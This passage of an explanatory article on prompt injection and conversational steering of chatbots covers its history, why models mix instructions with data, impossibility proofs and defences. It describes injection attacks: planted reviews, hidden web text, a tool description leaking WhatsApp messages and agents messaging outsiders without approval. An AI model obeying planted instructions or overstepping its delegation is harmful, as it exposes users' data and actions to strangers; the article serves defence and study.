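# Prompt injection and the steering of deployed chatbots through ordinary conversation

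## What a deployed chatbot is and how it can depart from its operator's intentions

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a business or person, called its operator, has set to work on a particular job, such as answering customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The operator writes the chatbot's standing instructions, but its replies do not always match the operator's intentions. One cause is prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. Another is conversational steering, in which someone moves the chatbot away from those intentions through ordinary conversation, with no explicit command to override anything. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first in the third version of its list for language-model applications,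 published in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### The parts of a customer-service chatbot

On its own, a language model only takes a stretch of text and produces the next token (a word or a piece of a word), then the next, until the reply is complete. It contains no record of a particular shop's stock or customers, so the operator's software has to supply this information as text every time it runs the model. The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it produces the next token, and it has a fixed maximum length.

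The system prompt usually comes first and holds the operator's standing instructions on what the chatbot is for, what tone to take and what it may offer. Companies use different terms for the parties involved. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls the operator the "developer" and reserves "system" messages for OpenAI itself. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), uses "operators" for those who build on Anthropic's platform and "users" for those who talk to what the operators have built.

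The conversation so far comes next. The software resends the earlier messages and replies at each turn because the model has no other record of them. This gives the software a good deal of control. OpenAI, for example, lets operators submit any sequence of messages, including "assistant" replies that no model generated. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, OpenAI's software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

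Many chatbots also work from retrieved documents. The software searches a help site, an order database or the open web and pastes what it finds into the model's context window. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists emails, product reviews and support tickets among the material that ends up there.

The last part is the tools, which are programs the model can call. The window lists each tool with a description and the format a request must take. When the model outputs a request in that format, the software runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the end of its turn. A model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or changing prices, is called an agent.

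The software, not the model, labels each message with its source. Instructions from different sources can conflict, so OpenAI trains its models to rank them in what is known as an instruction hierarchy. An operator's instruction outranks a user's, and text from tools or inside quotation marks has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully behave as its *Model Spec* describes.

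### One question on its way through

In an invented example, a customer tells a camping gear shop's chatbot that the tent she bought five weeks ago has a torn seam, gives her order number, and asks whether she can still return it. The shop's software labels this as a user message and places it after the system prompt, which contains instructions to be courteous and follow the published returns policy. The software then searches the help pages for returns and faults and pastes in the two closest passages. It adds descriptions of two tools, one for looking up an order and one for issuing a prepaid return label, and sends all of this to the model.

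The model first outputs a request to the order tool, with the order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result (one tent, delivered 34 days ago) and runs the model again on the longer text. This time the output is a reply to the customer, which says that the ordinary thirty-day limit has passed but the policy allows sixty days for faulty goods, and asks whether she would like a label. When she says yes, a third run produces a request to the label tool, and a fourth produces a sentence with a link.

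The customer has seen two short replies but not the system prompt, the help passages or the lookup. OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that the operator's instructions exist. The model's input came from several sources. The shop wrote the system prompt and the help pages, the customer wrote her question, and a database supplied the order details. If the shop had also let the chatbot search its product reviews, strangers would have written some of that input too.

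### How the problem got its name

The problem began with this practice of joining texts from different writers. On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. His prompt asked for a sentence to be translated from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that task and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to his own part of the prompt that the text might contain tricks, along with an instruction to translate it anyway, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

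A day later the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed calling the flaw "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that businesses were already building products on GPT-3 by adding a stranger's text to the end of their own instructions. Within the week, on 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work, and Twitter users soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

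Willison (2025) credited the phrase "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022. Ten days before that, the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, which confirmed receipt within half an hour (Preamble, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, 2022). The problem became widely known in September 2022.

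### Injection, jailbreak and steering

Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the person using the chatbot. In a mild example from OpenAI, an operator sets up a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and tells it to give hints but never the full solution. The pupil tells it to forget those instructions and solve the problem. If the tutor then writes out the answer, the pupil has carried out a direct injection.

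In indirect injection, a third party places the text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant never touches the recruiter's system, and the recruiter types nothing unusual.

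A jailbreak gets a model to break the safety rules of its developer, the company that trained it. It differs from injection in whose rules are broken. OpenAI's rules, for instance, forbid its models to reproduce a protected book in full, even where an operator has set the model up as a library assistant and told it to hand out whole books. A user who gets the full text of a protected children's story from the model through a game of make-believe has jailbroken it. A camping shop's limit on discounts is a business rule, so getting round it is not a jailbreak. Willison (2024), in a post complaining that people often confuse the two, says an attack is prompt injection only if software has joined trusted and untrusted text.

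Conversational steering needs none of this. Suppose the camping shop's system prompt rules out discounts. A customer mentions that he has bought from the shop every summer and that this tent is for his daughter's first trip, and he asks whether anything can be done about the price. After a few friendly turns, the chatbot offers him 15% off. He never told the model to disregard anything, and he may have been sincere throughout. The offer is a commitment, meaning a statement by a chatbot that a customer could take as binding on the operator.

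### Where the borders blur

Lies about identity don't fit these definitions well. Suppose a customer of the same shop falsely claims to manage one of its branches and asks for the staff price. She gives no override command, and her request would be proper if her claim were true. The system prompt may even grant staff a lower price, in which case the model follows the operator's rule but applies it to a false claim. Under these definitions, this is conversational steering. It is also ordinary fraud of a kind that shops faced long before chatbots, and the remedy, checking a staff login before applying the price, is just as old.

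Commands and persuasion also overlap. OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's message change how they interpret higher-ranking instructions, whether the message is an order, a moral appeal, a clever argument or a request to role-play. For the company training the model, these are all one problem, but a filter designed to detect orders will miss the other three.

Pasted text can make an indirect injection look like a direct one. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes a web article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email and send the results to an outside address. A stranger wrote the line, but it arrives inside the user's own message, under the user's label. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask about the odd line before acting on it.

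An operator's intentions also include rules that the system prompt doesn't state. OpenAI imagines a car dealer's chatbot with authority to offer deals from a catalogue, and a user who orders it to sell a car for a dollar. The dealer never wrote a rule against this, so the model has to infer one. When a user steers a chatbot into what seems to be breaking an instruction, the model has often failed to make this kind of inference.

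Organisations that publish definitions of prompt injection also disagree. OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. That would include the customer with the camping daughter. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to instructions from a third party, which excludes the pupil and the mathematics tutor. Counts of "prompt injections" made under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

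### Steered, wrong or unchecked

News reports of a chatbot giving something away can describe three different kinds of event. In the first, someone steered the chatbot through injection or ordinary conversation. In the second, a customer asked an honest question and the chatbot answered incorrectly, for example by stating a ninety-day returns period that the shop has never had. In the third, the software around the model failed to check something that ordinary code could have checked. A refund tool that pays whatever card number it receives, without comparing it to the card on the order, will eventually pay the wrong person, even if the model's replies are sensible.

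Security bodies treat these as separate problems. The NCSC's list of language model flaws includes stating falsehoods as fact, gullibility when asked leading questions, and proneness to prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 list, which SC Media sets out in full, has separate entries for prompt injection, misinformation and improper output handling.

How often each occurs is harder to say. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, by number of recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten, while misinformation ranks among the leading threats. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, which leaves few clean cases to reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found little worth taking. Either way, a chatbot that goes wrong in public has quite possibly just made a mistake, and evidence that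 somebody steered it has to come from the conversation itself.

One incident can fit more than one description. If the camping shop's chatbot agrees to sell a tent for nothing and the checkout accepts a price of zero, the customer steered the model and the checkout did not check the price. An NCSC definition of prompt injection even includes the harm that follows when another system accepts the model's output unchecked. A screenshot of the final offer is not enough to show which descriptions apply. An outsider would need the whole transcript, the system prompt and some account of what the software did with the reply.

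### What tools changed

The Twitter bot of 2022 could only post, so its operator suffered little more than embarrassment. Chatbots then began to read and do more. Rijo recounts that in February 2023 Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed. Once a model can use a mailbox or a means of payment, a planted sentence can lead it to send an email or make a purchase, and some of these actions are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks the company sees in the real world increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing things, more than simple orders to override instructions.

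David C advises that if a chatbot calls tools based on its own output, the operator should assume an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. With the camping shop's two tools, an attacker could read other people's orders and print free return labels. If the shop added a refund tool, the attacker could also take whatever money that tool can pay out. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule of giving a system only the powers its task needs. OWASP moved "excessive agency", its name for chatbots with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, from sixth place to third in 2026.

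Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is misled into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. In the shop example, the stranger isn't allowed to issue labels, so they get the chatbot to do it. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it separates an instruction from the material it is reading.

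## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

The operator handles each message in a conversation as a separate, labeled item. The model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of numbers, and the labels are numbers in the same sequence.

### One row of tokens

Before the model runs, a program called a tokeniser splits the contents of the context window into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For the camping shop, the resulting sequence contains the system prompt, the customer's question, the help passages and the order record, in that order, along with their labels. In harmony, a message format that OpenAI documents for developers who assemble their own prompts, token 200006 marks the start of a message, 200008 separates the header naming the role from the content, and 200007 marks the end. No everyday word has these numbers,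 but they belong to the same vocabulary as the numbers for words.

The model then uses a single lookup table to turn each number in the row into a vector, a long list of values fixed during training. The word "refund" therefore gets the same vector whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared system prompts from four public collections with 50,000 user messages, using the tokenisers of three model families. They found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

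The next step, called attention, mixes the vectors. At the position where the next token will appear, each layer of the model computes a weighted sum over the row. Pant and colleagues split that sum by source:

$$h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j v_j$$

Here T is the set of tokens the operator wrote and U is the set from anyone else. The vector v_j is what token j contributes, and α_j is its weight. The two sums form one vector, with no record of which part came from whom. The weights on U can't all be zero, because a model that gave no weight to the customer's question could not answer it.

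After many such layers, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The model generates requests to tools in the same way. As David C writes, inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". If a sentence in a product review makes the tokens of a refund request more probable, the model may output that request, and no separate step checks whether the reviewer was entitled to make it.

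### Why labels influence a model without binding it

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), role labels began as a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. People got answers by writing the names of two speakers into the prompt, which made a reply the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the names with special tokens that the software inserts, and over time they used those tokens for more purposes, including marking whose instructions the model should follow.

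A role label affects a language model's output because its training included many examples in which text labeled "user" led to compliance and text labeled "tool" served as information. Instruction hierarchy training strengthens this association, but no mechanism enforces it the way an operating system blocks writes to a read-only file. The model also learns associations with other features of a text, such as its phrasing. A direct request worded the way users usually word them resembles the many requests the model learned to carry out, whatever its label.

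Ye and colleagues compared the two influences. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words.

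They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time placing users' messages under a "tool" label. The classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. These readings also predicted whether injections would succeed. In 1,000 trial injections against an agent, 2% succeeded in the group whose commands scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group that scored highest.

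Ye and colleagues found that models treated text less and less as system text the further it was from the start of the context window, and that inserting extra system labels made no difference. They suggest this is why long system prompts become less effective. The models they tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may track labels better.

Pant and colleagues raise the simpler objection that an outsider can type the same characters as a label. Software can handle this by treating typed imitations as plain text. The problem Ye and colleagues found is harder to solve, because an attacker who can't produce a genuine label can still write like someone whose instructions the model follows.

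### How databases solved a similar problem

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and its early users also joined commands and strangers' text into one string. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's balance by pasting the name from a web form between two quotation marks. For a customer named O'Brien, the resulting command is:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'`

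The database reads the apostrophe in "O'Brien" as the closing quotation mark, so it ends the name at "O", tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. O'Brien's name has accidentally changed the structure of the command. An attacker can do this deliberately by entering text that forms a valid command and returns other people's accounts.

GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the standard repair, a parameterised query:

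`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program first sends the database this command with the question mark in place. The database's parser, which works out the structure of commands, determines that this one fetches a single column from a single table wherever the stored name equals a value still to come. The program supplies the name only after that. Because the parser has already finished, nothing in the name can add a condition or start a second command. The database compares "O'Brien" with the stored names as seven characters, and it compares an attacker's text in the same way and finds no match. GitHub notes that some parts of a query can't be parameterised, and programmers have to protect those by other means. Where the method applies, it works against every possible input.

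The camping shop could try the same thing with a prompt that reads "Summarise this review: ?" and send the review separately. This achieves nothing, because no parser has settled what the first part means before the second part arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to natural language lacking the kind of formal grammar that tells an SQL parser where code ends and data begins. An order in English can look like a question, a remark or a line in a story, so a programmer has no equivalent of the apostrophe to watch for.

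Data has to affect the result of both a database query and a language model's summary. In the query, the customer's name determines which balance the database returns, but only through a comparison that the programmer chose in advance. In the summary, a review should determine what the summary contains, but the model processes the review through the same weighted sums as the instruction to summarise, and nothing limits the review to supplying content.

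Older computers had this problem in their memory. A running program keeps its data near the information that controls what it does next. In a buffer overflow, an oversized input spills into that control information, and the machine executes the attacker's data. Pant and colleagues date the first warning to 1972 and estimate that engineers needed about three decades to contain the problem. In 2003 the chipmaker AMD introduced processors that could mark regions of memory as non-executable. Attackers found ways around this and each of the other defences, but together the defences made attacks much harder, and newer programming languages eliminated the flaw.

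SQL injection had a similar history. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and are now rare on websites. Both histories are somewhat encouraging because engineers did eventually enforce the separation between code and data. But in those systems the two really were different, and David C doubts that language models have such a difference to enforce.

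### The case that no complete fix will come

David C's argument, published on 8 December 2025, starts from a difference between databases and language models. A database engine handles instructions differently from data, so a parameterised query can keep the two apart, whereas a language model processes every token in the same way. Detecting suspicious text, training the model to favour its instructions and highlighting which passages are data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. He concludes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

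He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, and the way programmers repair an ordinary confused deputy shows why. Suppose the camping shop has a conventional program that prints return labels for any order number the website passes to it. A stranger enters someone else's order number, and the program, which is allowed to print labels, prints one. To fix this, the programmer has the website pass along the identity of the person asking and has the program check that the order belongs to that person. The repair works because each request comes from one identifiable party.

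A chatbot computes its request for a label from everything in its context window, including the system prompt, the customer's message and the help pages. The software can record who wrote each passage, but it has no record of whose words produced the request. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises operators to treat injection as a risk to reduce, and to avoid using language models for jobs where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

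Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in a post about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It adds that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to guarantee that an attack can never work. OpenAI has little to gain from exaggerating its own browser's weaknesses, so the admission deserves some weight, but the post does not base its conclusion on the design of the model.

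The comparison with scams also points to a different cause. People fall for scams because they can't tell whether a request is genuine, though they can usually tell a letter from an order. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have trouble telling whether a request is genuine.

### When the right instruction is unclear

Useful material often contains instructions that an agent should follow. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a page with an instruction to confirm an action by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not complete the task.

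Designers of defences therefore have to write exceptions. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for injections. One of its rules exempts instructions necessary for the user's task. Another exempts content from a source the user has named, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor treats instructions in that email as harmless. Both rules are sensible, but the second makes the user's safety depend on whether the email really came from Alice and whether she means well.

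A model that ignores a planted instruction does not necessarily treat it as data. In Riley Goodside's 2022 experiment, the right response was to translate the planted sentence into French. A model that left the sentence out would have resisted the injection but failed at the translation. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model carries out a planted instruction, processes it as part of the material or suppresses it. Tests that measure only obedience score processing and suppression equally, so they can overstate how well a model separates instructions from data.

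Sometimes the problem is a factual claim in outside content. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that claim if it is true, but a defence that cut off all influence from outside content would block it whether or not it was true.

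Users add to the difficulty by not stating much of what they want. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in a standard test of agents by how much the user specified. Some requests gave every detail, such as a change of address that included the new address. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a particular file. The vaguest told the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

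With no defence in place, a fixed set of planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of the vaguest tasks, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of the tasks in two more specific groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same gap. Both are older models, and this particular attack almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves. When the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions a page contains, an attacker's addition to the page looks like part of the task. OpenAI similarly advises users to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

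Agents make mistakes when users delegate vaguely, even if nobody is attacking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests from another person without specifying what was off limits, and that person then asked for something outside the arrangement. Three recent models complied in 30% to 36% of cases when they had no earlier interactions to refer to. When a series of ordinary requests had first shown what the arrangement covered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still complied in about 24%.

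In another 100 scenarios, an email thread combined a permitted internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of them and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, those rates fell to 12% and zero, so users can evidently prevent much of this problem by saying what they want.

Users may not state some of their expectations until an agent violates them. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, describe a user who asks an agent to handle requests for a report. An outsider asks for a copy and the agent sends one, as instructed. The user would have wanted to be asked first, but the task didn't say so. Weng and colleagues tried to address this by giving the agent a memory of the user's past corrections. In their tests, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after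 80, though the agent still had to make some of the mistakes before it could learn from them.

### How much the impossibility results prove

Several papers from 2026 go further than David C and offer proofs that complete prevention is impossible, but each proof covers less than its headline claim.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the request is genuine and one in which an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore act on the request with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability p. These error rates always add up to one, so making the agent more cautious lowers the second only by raising the first by the same amount.

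The argument is sound, and it also applies to a human clerk given the same email. But it holds only while the two situations cannot be told apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not show that every deployment contains two such situations. A digital signature, a check against company records or a question to the user can show which situation it is, as the staff login does in the camping shop.

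Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, examine filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt a danger score and call the prompt safe if its score is below some threshold. They require the filter to leave safe prompts unchanged, turn similar prompts into similar rewrites, and output only safe prompts.

No filter can leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every unsafe prompt safe. If the danger scores of a series of safe prompts get closer and closer to the threshold, the filter leaves each of those prompts unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which is unsafe because its score is exactly at the threshold. Under further assumptions about how steeply danger rises, a region of unsafe prompts also gets through. Bhatt and colleagues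 checked the theory with the proof assistant Lean.

A prompt exactly on the threshold is not very harmful, so how much the result matters in practice depends on those further assumptions. Bhatt and colleagues also list defenses the theorem does not rule out, including better training, changes to the model itself, human review, and any filter that rejects suspicious prompts. The filter matters most to an operator because it can switch directly from "allow" to "block".

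The theorem of Pant and colleagues comes closest to David C's argument, because it concerns the shared row of tokens itself. They ask that a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool, should depend only on what an outsider's text means and never on how the outsider happens to encode it. One part of the proof asks how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal vectors alone. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

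$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical spreads of vectors and 1 when the spreads never overlap. Any overlap means some error. For single words the overlap is certain, since both kinds of text contain "the" and "you". For the richer vectors deeper in the model, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume it. The other main part of the proof is that training covers a finite number of phrasings, whereas a message can have endlessly many.

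Good behaviour on the tested phrasings therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest. But the proof's last step assumes that if nothing guarantees the right decision on an untested phrasing, the decision is wrong. That is invalid, because a model may handle a phrasing correctly even though nobody can prove beforehand that it will. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, both models refused the harmful requests every time, although the wording of their replies changed.

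So the theorem supports the claim that nobody can prove such a model safe by testing and training it. It does not show that every such model is unsafe, or how often one would fail. An operator can also have a guarantee about the whole system's behaviour without having one about the model's. If the camping shop's chatbot has no refund tool, no text in its window can make it pay a refund. Pant and colleagues therefore exclude from their theorem systems in which separate software authorises each action.

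### Marking the source of every token

The best case against pessimism is a model that encodes each token's source in its vector, where no text can alter it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built one by changing a single step. The operator's software tells the model which tokens are instructions and which are data. Instruction tokens get their usual vectors. For data tokens, the model splits the vector into pairs of values and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "refund" in a customer's email then has a different vector from "refund" in the system prompt, and nothing the customer writes can undo the rotation.

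Zverev and colleagues made this change to six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed a stray instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a model credit if it followed the instruction only when it was among the instructions. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of conventional versions of the same models, with little loss of usefulness. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. When they gave the planted text unrotated vectors, the model followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

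Pant and colleagues count this design among those their impossibility theorem does not cover. That does not guarantee security, and an attack success rate of 28.1% is far from safe. The rotation reliably marks which tokens are data, but how the model uses that mark still depends on training. Zverev and colleagues tested small models against fixed sets of attacks, so larger models trained specifically to resist injection might do much better, and an adaptive attacker might do more damage.

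Zverev and colleagues also studied only single exchanges in which the software can label text as instruction or data in advance. A customer's message to a shop's chatbot is partly both, because it makes a request the chatbot should act on and may contain claims the chatbot should not take on trust. They suggest that further rotations could represent more levels of authority, but they have not tested this.

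Most operators could not adopt the design on their own. *ResumeShield* (2026), which deals with software for screening job applications, points out that a team using a model hosted by another company cannot change how that model represents text. The model's developer would have to make the change. Even then, an agent that reached the page asking for a confirmation code could identify the request with certainty as outside data, but would still have to determine whether to enter the code.

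## How injected instructions reach a chatbot and redirect it

A third party who plants an instruction in a web page or an email usually can't see the chatbot that will read it or choose when it runs. An indirect injection like this therefore succeeds only if each later step happens without the attacker's further help: the operator's software retrieves the text, the model treats it as a request, a tool carries the request out, and the result leaves the system.

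### From a product review to a public post

Suppose the camping shop now has its chatbot help customers choose what to buy. The chatbot can search product reviews, look up a customer's past orders, and post questions on a product's public page for other shoppers to answer. A prankster writes a mostly ordinary review of a camping stove, but in one passage asks shopping assistants to post the customer's latest purchase on the stove's page.

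The prankster needs a place to leave text that the chatbot will later read, and the shop provides one by publishing reviews from anyone. The text also has to stay up, which it won't if someone at the shop notices and deletes it. People who plant text on web pages often hide it for this reason. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 planted instructions and found that about 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page. Some were in parts of the file that browsers don't display, and others in tiny or very pale text. A review form that accepts only plain text prevents most of these hiding methods, though a moderator skimming hundreds of reviews could still miss a sentence.

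The attack has no effect until a customer asks about something the review covers, such as whether the stove works in wind. The software then has to select this review and paste the relevant passage into the context window. If it passes on only star ratings, or only the opening lines, the attack probably fails.

The format of the text also affects how often models follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the planted instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when software had reduced the page to plain text, and in 1.1% when it kept the page's HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of the difference arose because the HTML was too long for some models, which then produced no usable summary. But a shorter format that kept the page's structure also gave 1.1%, with few such failures,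 so the structure probably helped models resist the instructions.

Next, the model has to treat the passage as a request, which can happen because it cannot reliably tell content from commands. The model is also responding to the system prompt and the customer's question, so it may ignore the passage and answer the question about wind. A model can also point out the planted instruction and follow it anyway, as Khodayari and colleagues saw in six of their 5,200 runs.

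Even then, the model has only produced text. For that text to cause an action, it must be a valid request to a tool, the tool must be able to do what is requested, and the software must run the request without asking anyone for approval. The shop has allowed this by letting the chatbot read order histories and post publicly on its own. If the customer had to approve each post, she would see a draft announcing that she had bought a sleeping bag, and would probably refuse.

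Finally, the result has to reach someone outside the system or take effect there. In this example, the prankster can read the post on a public page. Information can also leave in less obvious ways, because any request the software sends to an outside address may carry it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Without the posting tool, the prankster would learn nothing, although the passage could still spoil the answer about the stove.

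An attack that needs this many failures will usually not work. But the review stays on the page without further effort from the prankster. If the attack worked in one conversation in a thousand, and ten thousand customers asked about the stove, it would work about ten times.

### The first systematic account

Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone other than the user. It describes how an attacker can place instructions on a public page or in a code library for a system to retrieve, or send them directly, for instance by email. The attacker can also trick users into pasting the instructions in, or hide them in an image.

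Greshake and colleagues then classified what an attacker might achieve, adapting categories from conventional computer security. The categories are gathering information, fraud, breaking into systems, spreading malware, manipulating content and making a service unusable. They classified threats rather than techniques so that the list would still apply as techniques improved. This was a good decision, since the flaws and campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026 fit the categories easily.

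For their tests, the researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing could reach a real person. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They stored the test pages on their own computers.

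In one Bing Chat test, the planted text gave the chatbot the goal of learning the user's real name but no method for doing so. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. The model came up with the small talk itself, so whoever planted the text did not need to script a conversation.

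Tools and memory could help an injected instruction spread and persist. In one test, an email containing a planted instruction led the mock assistant to send that instruction to people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might read it and do the same. In another, the assistant saved part of a planted instruction in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then the instruction took effect again.

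Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed certain jailbreaks, but the same text worked when it came from a web page. The filter evidently checked the user's messages but not everything the model read.

The study showed that these attacks were possible in real products, but it did not report how often they succeeded. Instructions planted in code could influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but they had much less effect inside larger programs.

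### What has changed since 2023

Greshake and colleagues designed their mock assistant before Bing Chat's launch as a guess at future products, which now offer most of its tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan a task, call tools, store information in memory and revise their plans as results come in, with far fewer human checks than actions. An early mistake can therefore affect many later steps before anyone notices. In the shop, a planted passage might influence a series of searches and posts, where a simpler chatbot would have given one bad answer.

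Some agents also start work without a question from the user, for example when an email arrives. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may then need no direct input from the user.

Attackers can gain more from browsers with built-in agents, because the agents act on websites where the user is already logged in. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation led Comet, Perplexity's browser, to reveal a user's saved passwords.

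Agents also read more kinds of text. Coding agents, which write and run software, load certain project files at the start of every session and treat them as instructions. Anyone who can change such a file has the same authority over the agent as a trusted author, and doesn't need to trick the model into mistaking content for a command. Even a tool's description can carry an injection. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a tool's description led an agent to send a user's WhatsApp messages to a stranger.

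Models have become harder to fool in some respects. In the summary tests by Khodayari and colleagues, proprietary commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs. But most of the instructions people had left on real web pages were crude, and the models had no tools. Attacks succeed more often in laboratory tests with more determined attackers.

### Flaws that companies have repaired

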